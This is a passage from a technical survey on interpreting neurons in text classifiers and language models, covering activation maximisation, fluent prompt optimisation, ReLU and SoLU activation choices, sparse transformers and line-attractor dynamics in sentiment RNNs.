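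If the entries can take any value, gradient ascent makes some of them very large or negative, which is nothing like the network's usual input. Applying a softmax to each row prevents this. Row t becomes a set of positive weights **p**ₜ that add up to one, and the network receives a weighted average of word embeddings at that position. However, the best average may mix many words, and choosing the word with the largest weight may then give a much lower activation. Poerner and colleagues therefore add noise and a temperature τ:

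$$\tilde{\mathbf{p}}_t = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\log \mathbf{p}_t + \mathbf{g}_t}{\tau}\right), \qquad g_{t,v} = -\log(-\log u_{t,v})$$

Each u is a random number between 0 and 1. With this form of noise, called Gumbel noise, choosing the largest entry is the same as drawing a word at random with probabilities **p**ₜ. The temperature τ controls how strongly the mixture favours the most heavily weighted word. Without the noise, two words with weights 0.6 and 0.4 keep those weights at τ = 1 but get 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The search starts at a high temperature to try mixtures, then gradually lowers it until almost all the weight at each position is on one word.

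Poerner and colleagues tested this method on Imaginet, a model with two GRUs of 1,024 units each, which they trained on 566,435 image captions. One GRU predicts the next word of the caption, and the other predicts visual features of the scene. The constructed five-word phrases produced significantly higher activations in both GRUs than the best phrases found by searching the captions.

| Unit | Best phrase in the captions | Constructed phrase |
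|---|---|---|
| Score for "race" as next word | finish line at a horse (9.45) | horsed horseback motocycles enthusiast they (13.32) |
| Score for "umbrella" as next word | a woman sitting under an (13.28) | campbell lawn raincoat under an (17.54) |
| A visual feature | pizza a sandwich and appetizers (48.44) | fangs calzone raspberries sandwhich pizzas (64.46) |

The misspellings come from the model's vocabulary. The caption search suggests that the "race" unit is about horses, while the constructed phrase shows that it also responds to motorbikes. Captions rarely mention both. The constructed phrases also help separate things that always occur together in the data. Nearly every caption contains words like "a" and "and", so a top caption cannot show whether a unit's activation depends on them. The constructed phrases kept "under an" for the word-predicting GRU but usually dropped such words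 for the visual one, which seems not to respond to them.

These three units are in the output layers, where activations have no upper limit. The GRU's hidden units are more like the features of a recurrent classifier, but tanh limits each of them to 1, and Poerner and colleagues found it easy to get close to that limit. They therefore maximised the average of groups of units whose activations rose and fell together. If many unrelated texts bring a unit to 0.99, we can learn little about the unit from the text that the search happens to return. For an LSTM, maximising the cell state might help, since it can grow beyond 1.

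### Attempts on BERT

Bäuerle and Wexler applied the same method to BERT, starting each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the neuron. With that start, the search should easily have matched or exceeded the corpus activations, but some runs ended with a lower activation than they began with. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, although the sentence soon became gibberish. Changing a whole sentence worked less often than changing a single word.

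They found two likely causes. In one search for a single word, the best choice was "hands", but the mixture gave it little weight early on. As the temperature fell, the search could not return to it and was left with the word fragments "pile", "gas" and "gles", none of which activated the neuron much. The other cause was that similar words could have very different effects. One neuron responded strongly to "for" but much less to the words with the closest embeddings, so there was no slope for gradient ascent to follow.

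The method worked better when Bäuerle and Wexler tried to recover a sentence from the activations of an entire layer, especially an early one. This may be because an entire layer constrains the text far more than a single neuron does.

Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the result be a word. They placed one free vector between BERT's two special tokens, adjusted it by plain gradient ascent to maximise one unit's output, and then measured how close it was to any word. They did this for 924 units, a random tenth of the 9,216 in BERT's 12 layers (768 outputs per layer). They used BERT without fine-tuning it for classification.

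The optimised vectors produced an average activation of 42.5. Baeumel and colleagues also ran every word in the vocabulary through BERT, and the best word for each unit averaged only 1.28, or 3% as much. The optimised vectors were only slightly longer than word vectors, so length does not explain the gap. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.124, slightly below the similarity between "sofa" and "unit" (0.15) and far below that between "sofa" and "couch" (0.67). This is no more than one would expect by chance, since a random vector with 768 entries has a similarity of about 0.15 to the nearest of 30,000 other random vectors. For 99.7% of the units, the nearest word was not the word that activated the unit most.

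Baeumel and colleagues call their results a cautionary tale because the results suggest that a single BERT unit can't be faithfully described by a word, even if some method always supplies a word for it. The 3% figure supports this less than it appears to, because BERT receives only word vectors in use. An activation of 42.5 therefore never occurs, and a unit could still distinguish words at lower activations. Baeumel and colleagues also acknowledge that their vectors may be adversarial inputs, which exploit quirks of the network, because nothing in the search kept the vectors near real words.

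A second experiment gives some evidence that the search itself works. For each of 100 words, they took the units that the word activated most, relative to each unit's maximum over the vocabulary, and optimised a vector for the whole group. The word nearest to this vector was never the original word with 10 units, but it was in 48% of cases with 100 units, 67% with 250 and 65% with 450. Information about a word thus seems to be distributed over a few hundred units. But the experiments used only one word at a time, so single units may still respond to phrases or contexts.

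### Keeping the text fluent

Newer methods swap real tokens, which avoids producing vectors that lie between words. They build on Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for finding prompts that make language models ignore their safety training. Applied to a unit, GCG uses gradients at each step to estimate how much every possible swap would raise the unit's activation. It picks some of the most promising swaps at random, runs the network on the resulting texts, and keeps the text with the highest activation. The estimates can be poor, but the method measures the final activation on a real sequence of tokens.

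GCG usually produces gibberish. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, therefore added a penalty for improbable text:

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = f(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

Here f is the activation, n is the number of tokens, and p is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. The average in the second term is the text's cross-entropy, which is lower for more predictable text. Since the best λ differs between features, the method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), keeps eight texts with different values of λ. The user can then choose between fluency and activation.

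One neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, responded to phrases like "for example" and "i.e.". EPO produced combinations such as "i.e. for example" that activated it even more strongly, and showed that it also responded strongly to the typo "exmaple". At comparable fluency, EPO's texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 higher than the best texts from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. But Thompson and colleagues warn that this neuron is polysemantic (it responds to several unrelated things). Only activations above 5 were mainly about examples, so the constructed texts show only what the neuron responds to at the top of its range.

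The advantage of constructed text over ordinary text depends on how fluent the text must be. When Thompson and colleagues searched for texts that matched random directions in the model's activation space, EPO did best if there was no fluency limit. With a cross-entropy limit of 6, near the upper end of normal text, scanning 100 million tokens did slightly better.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tried to improve the fluency of EPO on 205 sparse features, which a small additional network extracts from a language model's activations. In one version, GPT-4o periodically rewrites the candidate texts. In another, a second language model fills in new words around the tokens that activate the feature most. The fill-in version beat the top dataset examples on 97% of the features, though with a looser cross-entropy limit of 9. It also corrected some feature descriptions. When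 GPT-4o wrote texts based on one feature's published description, they barely activated the feature, and the search showed that it mostly responds to the number "1". Another feature seemed to detect recent celebrities, but the search got higher activations with famous people from the past.

Fluency may matter less than these methods assume. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) combined GCG's swaps with a beam search, which builds several texts in parallel by adding likely tokens. On 486 sparse features of the language model Gemma 2 2B, it reached higher activations than GCG on 70% of features and than EPO on 79%. Three raters also judged how clearly the constructed texts showed each feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no significant difference to the ratings, and strong penalties lowered the activations. The ratings did correlate with activation (0.645), and texts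 that activated a feature more than its top dataset example nearly always showed the pattern clearly. However, the raters could see a description of the feature and its top examples, and recognising a known pattern in gibberish is easier than discovering an unknown one.

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, find a neuron's patterns without constructing text. They split its weights into directions that each strongly affect a small set of vocabulary words and hardly affect most others. Descriptions based on these directions won two to three times as often as descriptions based on activating texts. But the method relies on the matrix that a language model uses to turn its internal vectors into words. A classifier's final layer produces labels instead of words, so the method would need a substitute for this matrix, such as the input embeddings.

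### When to trust a constructed text

Constructed texts are most useful when the data fit more than one description of a unit. In a classifier that separates surgeons' biographies from nurses', "she" may occur with nursing terms so often that a reader cannot tell from the biographies that activate a unit most whether it responds to the pronoun or the terms. A search can produce a text that contains one without the other. It can also find rare triggers, such as typos, and combinations that never occur in the data.

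If the constructed text activates the unit less than the best dataset example does, the search has failed and needs to be rerun from other starting points. This happens often. In 60 runs on the Pythia neuron, the maximum activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. If the texts from several successful runs have nothing recognisable in common, the unit may be polysemantic or the texts may be artefacts. Fragments and odd punctuation are also suspicious if the activation disappears when the text is rewritten in plain language.

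Real words can mislead too. Graham and colleagues used EPO to search for a sentence that would make "rash" the next word in a story about a politician's healthcare plan. EPO inserted "shingles" and "fever", which exploited the medical meaning of "rash" and revealed nothing about hasty plans.

One can also check a constructed text by comparing the activations it produces in earlier layers with those produced by the top dataset examples. If they differ greatly, the constructed text is probably poor evidence of how the unit behaves on ordinary input. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found such differences in unmodified image classifiers, where constructed images activated largely different intermediate units from natural images of the same class. They also added a circuit to a classifier that made activation maximisation produce arbitrary pictures, while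 accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A constructed text should be treated as a hypothesis about what the unit detects. To test it, one writes ordinary sentences with and without the suspected pattern, and accepts the description only if the unit also responds to the pattern in those sentences. For LSTM units and BERT's final features, one should also search for texts that minimise the unit, because negative values count as evidence too. Each search took Cardoso and colleagues about 80 seconds, and every feature needs its own, whereas one pass over a dataset finds the top examples for all features. One should therefore read the top examples first and run searches only for features that matter to the classifier and are still unclear.

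## Choosing activation functions that make units easier to read

Someone who can retrain a classifier can instead build it from units that are easier to describe. The smallest such change is to use a different activation function. In an LSTM, tanh allows units to take negative values, which is why each unit needs two word clouds.

### ReLU in LSTM cells

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues suggested replacing tanh with ReLU in LSTM cells, but did not test this. With ReLU, no feature could be negative, so one word cloud per feature would be enough. In their LSTM experiment, crowd workers judged each feature's two clouds separately, with ten answers per cloud, so a classifier with 30 features needed 600 answers, which one cloud per feature would reduce to 300.

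The features would indeed be non-negative. With ReLU instead of tanh as g, the function that produces the cell input, **z**ₜ is never negative. Neither are the gates, and the memory starts at zero, so at every word

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{z}_t \;\ge\; 0$$

The output **o**ₜ ⊙ h(**c**ₜ) is then non-negative, whether h is ReLU or tanh. As in a convolutional network, a feature's column in W determines which class it supports. Changing only h would also produce non-negative outputs, but the cell state could still fall below zero, and the output would stay at zero until positive updates raised the cell state above zero.

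Positive and negative content can also no longer cancel in the memory, so a value near zero is less ambiguous. When the cell state falls from one word to the next, forgetting must be the cause. If h is also ReLU, the unit's activation has no upper limit, so a search for texts that maximise it does not get stuck just below 1.

It is less clear that one cloud is enough, because single words can still have negative relevance. The cell input is

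$$\mathbf{z}_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_z \mathbf{x}_t + U_z \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_z)$$

and the sum inside the ReLU can contain terms of either sign. Suppose that "good" contributes 3 to this sum for some unit, that the previous output contributes −1 because the word before was "not", and that the constant is zero. The cell input is 2, and LRP divides it into 3 for "good" and −1 for the earlier text. If the previous output contributes −4 instead, the sum is −1, the ReLU returns zero, and neither word receives any relevance. Words that suppress a unit therefore show up in its explanations only when they fail to suppress it completely.

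A further limitation, which Godin, Degrave and colleagues (2017) point out in *Dual Rectified Linear Units (DReLUs)*, is that a memory that receives only positive content can add but not subtract, so only the gates can lower it. A complaint can subtract from a praise-detecting unit that uses tanh, but with ReLU it has to close the forget gate. Because the LRP rule that works best on LSTMs gives gates no relevance, ReLU may move part of a unit's behaviour to where LRP cannot trace it. The expected response would still detect words that suppress the unit, because the state falls when the network reads them. A single cloud would shorten the work and make the feature's class clearer, but a full description would need a separate list of suppressing words.

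### Growing states and how to limit them

A non-negative state can grow with the length of the text. If every word adds 1 and the forget gate stays at 1, the state after 150 words is 150. With a forget gate of 0.9, it levels off:

$$c_T = \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} 0.9^k = \frac{1-0.9^T}{1-0.9} \;\to\; 10$$

It already reaches 8.8 after 20 words. Without forgetting, a long review would activate the unit more than a short one with the same share of relevant words, so length itself would affect the final layer's output.

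Feedback is a worse problem. The output returns to the cell input at the next word through the matrix U_z, and if both g and h are ReLU, nothing limits it. Take a single unit with a forget gate of 0.9, input and output gates of 0.5, a recurrent weight of 1 and no other input. Its state follows

$$c_t = 0.9\,c_{t-1} + 0.5 \times 0.5\,c_{t-1} = 1.15\,c_{t-1}$$

and grows more than a thousandfold in 50 words, although the forget gate is the same as before. Keeping tanh for h would prevent this, since the output could not exceed 1, but it would also bring back the upper limit on the unit.

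Ravanelli, Brakel and colleagues (2017) used other remedies in *Improving speech recognition by revising gated recurrent units*. Their GRUs processed long sequences, because they received a new slice of sound every 10 milliseconds. With *batch normalisation*, which rescales each unit's summed input using its mean and spread over a batch of training examples, they had no numerical problems with ReLU. They also initialised the recurrent weights as an orthogonal matrix, which does not change the length of the vectors it multiplies. Batch normalisation makes a unit hardly any more difficult to describe, because after training it only multiplies each sum by one fixed number and adds another.

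Godin and colleagues avoided the feedback by using a quasi-recurrent neural network (QRNN). In this design, the gates and the new content depend on the last few words of the input and not on the previous output. The state is a running average:

$$\mathbf{c}_t = \mathbf{f}_t \odot \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + (1-\mathbf{f}_t) \odot \tilde{\mathbf{c}}_t$$

where **c̃**ₜ is the new content. An average cannot exceed the largest value that went into it, so the state cannot explode. Godin and colleagues wanted speed and deeper networks, but a QRNN with one layer should also be easier to read than an LSTM. The new content at each position is the score of a short phrase, as in a convolutional filter, and the forget gates only determine how long that score lasts. With several layers, this advantage mostly disappears, because the upper layers receive running averages instead of words.

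### Accuracy with ReLU

The most direct comparison on text classification comes from work on privacy. *CRYPTOGRU* (Feng, Lou and colleagues, 2020) compares tanh with ReLU in a GRU meant to run on encrypted text, where tanh is slow to compute. A GRU's new state is a weighted average of its old state and a candidate, so a ReLU candidate keeps the state non-negative, as in the LSTM. A one-layer GRU that classified reviews as positive or negative reached 84.8% on IMDB with tanh and 84.6% with ReLU. On Yelp, it reached 77.3% with tanh and 78.1% with ReLU.

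These differences could easily be due to chance, since Feng and colleagues report no repeated training runs. The Yelp result also deserves less weight than the IMDB one, because they report 91.3% elsewhere in the paper for their ReLU model on Yelp. Still, nothing here suggests that ReLU makes a sentiment classifier much less accurate. Feng and colleagues did not examine what the units responded to.

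ReLU slightly improved speech recognition in a GRU from which Ravanelli and colleagues had removed one of the two gates. Replacing tanh with ReLU, with the rest of the network unchanged, lowered the error rate on a standard test of recognising speech sounds from 15.2% to 14.9% with one kind of input and from 16.7% to 15.8% with another.

Godin and colleagues found a clear loss in a harder task, predicting the next word. They measured perplexity, for which lower is better: a perplexity of 80 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 80 equally likely words. A QRNN reached 80.0 with tanh but only 85.3 with ReLU. With ReLU, 80% of the cell states were within 0.1 of zero, compared with 10% for tanh. Their solution was to subtract one ReLU from another:

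$$f(a,b) = \max(0,a) - \max(0,b)$$

This *dual ReLU* lowered perplexity to 78.4. On IMDB, four-layer QRNNs reached 91.0% with dual ReLU and 90.5% with tanh, while an LSTM reached 90.9%. Godin and colleagues give no IMDB result for a single ReLU.

The dual ReLU brings back negative values and therefore the second cloud. In a QRNN, however, one could keep separate running averages for the two halves. Both averages would be non-negative, and the state would be exactly their difference. Each cloud would then describe a separate detector with its own weights. These detectors might be easier to understand than the positive and negative sides of one tanh unit.

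### LSTM cells designed for LRP

Arras and colleagues changed more than the activation function. They designed an LSTM cell whose memory never decreases, so that LRP has no cancelling contributions to divide:

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbf{z}_t &= a_g\,\sigma(W_z \mathbf{x}_t + \mathbf{b}_z) && \text{cell input}\\
\mathbf{i}_t &= \sigma(U_i \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_i) && \text{input gate}\\
\mathbf{c}_t &= \mathbf{c}_{t-1} + \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{z}_t && \text{cell state}\\
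\mathbf{o}_t &= \sigma(U_o \mathbf{y}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\mathbf{y}_t &= \mathbf{o}_t \odot a_h \tanh(\mathbf{c}_t) && \text{cell output}
\end{aligned}$$

The constants a_g and a_h set the range of the cell input and output, and are between 1 and 4. Each change has a benefit and a price:

| Change | Benefit | Price |
|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | Relevance does not fade with distance | The unit cannot drop outdated content |
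| Sigmoid instead of tanh for the cell input | Contributions are always positive and cannot cancel | The unit cannot subtract |
| Cell input depends only on the current word | The relevance of new content belongs to one word | The content is the same in every context |
| Gates depend only on earlier outputs | The current word acts only through its content | A word cannot open or close the gates as it arrives |
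| Negative constants in the cell input and input gate | Irrelevant words add almost nothing | Weak evidence also adds little |

The negative constants are necessary because a sigmoid is never zero. Without them, and with a_g = 2, an irrelevant word would have a cell input of 1. With the input gate half open, each such word would add 0.5 to the cell state, so 150 of them would bring it to 75. Since tanh is practically 1 above about 3, the unit would saturate within a few words. With constants of −5 for the cell input and −4 for the input gate, the lowest values that Arras and colleagues suggest, the same 150 words add only 0.04 in total.

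The final cell state of such a unit is

$$\mathbf{c}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{i}_t \odot \mathbf{z}_t$$

where **z**ₜ is fixed for each word in the vocabulary. One could therefore score every word for every unit directly from the weights, without running any texts. Context enters only through the input gate, which scales each word's score up or down.

When LRP reaches the cell input, the backward pass should stop and assign all the relevance there to the current word, because the cell input depends on nothing else. Continuing with the epsilon rule can reverse the sign of the word's relevance. For example, if the word contributes 3 to the sum and the constant contributes −5, the sum is −2, and the word receives 3/(−2) = −1.5 times the relevance, even though it raised the unit's value.

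Arras and colleagues also describe two simpler versions. The first has no output gate, so later words can't hide or reveal earlier content. The second has no gates at all and adds up the word scores. The researchers suggest that even this version can solve sequential problems. But according to its equations, a single layer reaches the same final state whatever the word order, so it could not tell "not bad, good" from "not good, bad".

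They tested only the version without an output gate, and they used a simple game instead of text. In the game, an agent moves along a line and collects coins, which count only after it has picked up a moneybag. The network learned to predict the final reward from the record of the game. LRP with no relevance for gates assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The network had stored the moneybag in one cell and used it to open the input gate of another cell that counted coins. The rules that give gates a share of the relevance did assign some to the moneybag. On ordinary LSTMs, the same rules had been almost as bad as choosing words at random.

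A sentiment classifier with these cells would probably treat negation in the same way. "Not" could reduce the effect of "good" only by closing a gate, so an LRP rule that assigns no relevance to gates would miss this effect. Using the new cells therefore also means reconsidering the choice of LRP rule. Arras and colleagues note that the simplified network may need more memory cells to match a standard LSTM, which would leave more units to describe.

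### ReLU and softmax linear units in transformers

Transformer neurons are hard to read more because many unrelated things activate them than because of the sign of their activations. BERT's neurons use GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that dips slightly below zero and is almost never exactly zero, so they lack ReLU's clear distinction between on and off.

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) studied OPT, a family of language models whose ReLU neurons are either on or exactly zero. In the largest model, which has 66 billion parameters, they found 5,351 neurons that detect specific tokens. Each was on at least 95% of the time when one of its few tokens appeared, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. One, for example, responded to "school", "schools" and "schooling". A word cloud would describe such a neuron almost perfectly. But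 these neurons were in the first half of the network, where over 70% of the neurons in some layers never activated.

One OPT model, with 350 million parameters, had no such sparsity. Unlike the others, it applies *layer normalisation* after each block of neurons or attention heads instead of before. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. BERT also normalises after each block, so changing its neurons to ReLU might not make them as readable as those in the other OPT models, though a single model is weak evidence for this.

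*Softmax Linear Units*, a 2022 paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced an activation function meant to make neurons more readable. The function multiplies each neuron's summed input by its softmax weight among all the neurons in the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(\mathbf{u}) = \mathbf{u} \odot \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{u})$$

If four neurons have summed inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, their activations are 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes about 80 to 1. Training therefore favours neurons that respond strongly to one thing over groups that respond weakly together. In blinded comparisons, people judged more neurons understandable in models with this function, and the models performed about as well as before.

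Some of the mixing returned, though. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that the suppressed neurons still respond weakly to many unrelated things, and a later layer normalisation can amplify these small activations. For example, a layer might have 1,000 neurons, half with a summed input of 1 and half with −1. SoLU shrinks these values to about 0.0018 and −0.0002. Layer normalisation then subtracts the mean and divides by the tiny standard deviation, which turns the values back into exactly 1 and −1. This restores the pattern across the 1,000 neurons to full strength, even though no single neuron was noticeably active after SoLU.

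*Softmax Linear Units* acknowledges that its activation function may make some features easier to read by hiding others. This is a serious drawback for debugging, because a person who reads only the strong activations would see clean neurons and could miss a bad pattern in the weak ones.

### Transformers with few active neurons

Rescaling can restore a small value but not a zero. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, therefore trained a language model in which only the eight most active neurons in each layer keep their values for a given token:

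$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\mathbf{x})\big)$$

TopK sets every neuron outside the top k to exactly zero. The model has five layers of 8,192 neurons and was trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4.

To measure readability, Korznikov and colleagues chose 100 neurons at random. GPT-4o-mini described each one from the texts that activated it most, then used only this description to sort 20 new texts into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The score is the share of texts it sorted correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

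| Model | Neurons per layer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 |
| Dense, same prediction loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 |
| Sparse, eight active neurons per layer | 8,192 | 0.866 |

The sparse model scores 43% higher than the dense model with the same loss. Width explains only a small part of the difference, since the dense model with 8,192 neurons scores just 0.667.

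The score shows that a short description can usually separate texts that activate a neuron from texts that don't. It does not measure how well the description predicts activation strength, and the test favours strongly activating texts. Half the test texts activate the neuron, but in ordinary text an average neuron in this model is active on about one token in 1,000. A description that wrongly matched 1% of the other tokens would pick out about ten wrong tokens for every right one.

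There is also some evidence that the neurons matter to the predictions. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues kept only 11 neurons, set all the others to zero, and still got 95% of this probability. When they removed those 11 instead, it fell to about a fifth. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reach 95%, so someone looking for the cause of a wrong prediction would have few neurons to check.

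However, the sparse model needs eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense one to reach the same loss, which raises the number of descriptions from 5,120 to 40,960. About 3.5% of its neurons are practically never active, and this share rises to 23% if the layers are twice as wide. From 35 trained models, Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the active neurons from 64 to eight requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss constant. All these models were tiny, so the estimate may not hold for a model of BERT's size.

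In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues trained a narrower, dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. About 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of what a typical dense neuron responded to. One dense neuron responded to body parts, verbs after "they", words that follow "together", and expressions of time. Its word cloud would mix all four patterns, although each had been clear in the sparse layer.

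Another option is to make the weights sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that transformers with nearly all weights at zero have smaller circuits and more readable neurons. It also reports that training them takes much more computation and that the benefits are hard to preserve beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Retraining may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that the neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, which leave the model unchanged. So a few neurons can account for a behaviour even in a dense model. But the low scores of the dense models above suggest that many of these neurons don't have a simple description.

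### Applying this to a BERT classifier

All these transformers are language models, and none of the experiments on their neurons involved a text classifier. Using softmax linear units or top-k neurons throughout a BERT classifier would normally require repeating the expensive pretraining stage, but most people start from a model that someone else has pretrained.

Another problem is that the FIND method would describe the 768 entries of BERT's final vector, not the new neurons. Each entry combines contributions from neurons and attention heads in every layer. Even if only a few neurons are active at a time, they can make all 768 entries nonzero.

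Changing only the end of the classifier would take less compute. Where an implementation has a tanh layer just before W, one could replace tanh with ReLU and fine-tune as usual. The features would then be non-negative, and a top-k rule could limit how many are active for each text. For BERT, this is the closest equivalent of the FIND suggestion. It would make clear which class each feature supports, but each feature would still combine information from twelve layers of mixed neurons and could still respond to several unrelated patterns. To test whether the change helps, one would train the classifier with and without it, then compare the two versions' accuracy and how well people's descriptions of the features predict the features' activations on new texts.

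## Following the whole hidden state when single units make no sense

Instead of describing a recurrent classifier's individual units, we can treat its whole hidden state as a single point that moves each time the network reads a word. With 256 units, the point moves through a space with 256 axes, and each text traces a path. If all the paths stay close to a simple shape such as a line, that shape and the way words move the point along it may explain most of what the classifier does.

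### Fixed points and memory lengths

Let **s**ₜ be the hidden state after word t and F the network's update, so that **s**ₜ = F(**s**ₜ₋₁, **x**ₜ). A *fixed point* is a state **s**\* that does not change when the input is zero:

$$\mathbf{s}^* = F(\mathbf{s}^*, \mathbf{0})$$

F is complicated, but near a fixed point its slopes give a good approximation. Replacing F by these slopes is called *linearisation*. If **d**ₜ = **s**ₜ − **s**\* is the distance and direction from the fixed point, then

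$$\mathbf{d}_t \approx J\,\mathbf{d}_{t-1} + K\,\mathbf{x}_t$$

The matrix J contains the effect of each unit's current value on each unit's next value, and K contains the effect of the word's embedding.

Some directions have the special property that J only stretches or shrinks a displacement along them. Such a direction is an *eigenvector*, and the factor is its *eigenvalue* λ. After k words without further input, a displacement along the eigenvector has been multiplied by λᵏ. If λ is below 1 in size, the displacement falls to about 37% of its original size after

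$$\tau = \left|\frac{1}{\ln|\lambda|}\right| \text{ words}$$

This gives a memory of 1.4 words for an eigenvalue of 0.5, about 50 words for 0.98 and about 1,000 words for 0.999. At the end of a 175-word review, the first word's effect would be practically gone with an eigenvalue of 0.5, but 3% of it would be left with 0.98 and 84% with 0.999.

In an LSTM cell with a constant forget gate and no feedback, the eigenvalue is simply the value of the forget gate. Feedback between units makes memory a property of combinations of units. For example, take two units with

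$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.74 & 0.24\\ 0.24 & 0.74 \end{pmatrix}$$

The sum of the two units shrinks by a factor of 0.98 per word, and their difference by a factor of 0.5. Suppose a word raises the first unit by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Ten words later, both units are at 0.41, so they store the word equally, although its initial effect would suggest a response of 1 in the first unit and 0 in the second.

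### Evidence adds up along a line

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied this analysis to networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. They trained LSTMs, GRUs, a simpler gated network called the UGRNN, and recurrent networks without gates. The data were 50,000 IMDB film reviews, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

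To find fixed points, they started from states that the trained network visits and adjusted each state by gradient descent to minimise

$$q = \frac{1}{n}\lVert \mathbf{s} - F(\mathbf{s},\mathbf{0})\rVert^2$$

where n is the number of units. They accepted states with q below 10⁻⁸, which means that a typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per word. This produced about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture.

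The points lay along a slightly curved line, which pointed in nearly the same direction as the final layer's weights, so the position along the line determines the classifier's score. Words like "amazing" push the state towards one end, words like "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words hardly move it. At each fixed point of the LSTM trained on Yelp, the direction along the line had a memory of roughly 1,000 words. The next two directions had memories of about 100 words, and the rest had shorter ones. A push along the line therefore lasts for the whole review, while a push away from it fades. Such a line is called a *line attractor*.

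Because the longest-lasting eigenvalue is close to 1, it hardly matters where in the review a word occurs. Its lasting effect on the final state is approximately

$$\mathbf{r}\,\left(\boldsymbol{\ell}^{\top} K \mathbf{x}_t\right)$$

where **r** is the direction along the line and **ℓ** measures how much of the word's push goes into that direction. The part in brackets is a single number for each word. The final state then depends on the sum of these numbers, so the network is essentially counting positive and negative words, with larger weights for stronger ones.

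Maheswaranathan and colleagues found much the same mechanism across architectures and datasets, though the ungated network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) still cites the line attractor as the explanation of how recurrent sentiment classifiers work.

How much of the network's behaviour this explains depends on the measure. Two or three dimensions contained about 90% of the variance in the LSTM's states. Linearising around the nearest fixed point predicted the next state with an error of about 10%, but the errors accumulated over many words, and the linearised network classified reviews much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so the poor classification came from the approximation, not from a limit on linear models.

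A *bag-of-words* model, which adds up one learned weight per word and ignores word order, reached 93.4% accuracy on Yelp, compared with 95.8% for the best recurrent network. The gap was only half a point on the Stanford sentences, and on IMDB the bag-of-words model beat all four networks. Counting words could therefore account for nearly all of the networks' accuracy, although two models with the same accuracy can make different mistakes.

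### How "not" and "extremely" change the next words

A network that only counted words could not tell "not bad" from "bad". In *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020) shuffled the words of each Yelp review and found that the accuracy of a GRU fell by about 4 points, to roughly the level of a bag of words. They looked for the mechanism behind this difference.

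They started with an invented language in which one word, an intensifier, doubled the value of the next word and another, a negator, reversed the values of the next four. In a GRU trained on this language, both words pushed the state off the line, where the same input had a different effect on the score. The state stayed off the line for one word after the intensifier and for four after the negator, exactly as long as their effects were supposed to last.

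To find such words in real reviews, they measured how much K changed after each of the 10,000 most common words. The largest changes came after words like "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also after less obvious ones like "zero" and "poisoning". They then measured how each of these modifiers changed the effect of 100 positive and 100 negative words. "Not" made positive words more negative and negative words more positive, "extremely" strengthened both, and "the" did almost nothing.

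A plane captured 96% of the variance in the pushes off the line, with negators on one side and intensifiers on the other. The state returned to the line within about five to ten words. The plane had a faster direction, with an average memory of 2.6 words, and a slower one, with an average memory of 4.3 words. "Zero" and "five" pushed the state only along the faster direction, which strongly changes the effect of "stars". This short memory suits phrases like "zero stars", where the modifier comes immediately before the word it affects.

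The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in which Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the hidden state's component in the modifier directions after every word. The GRU then treated "awesome" the same with or without "not", and its accuracy fell about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

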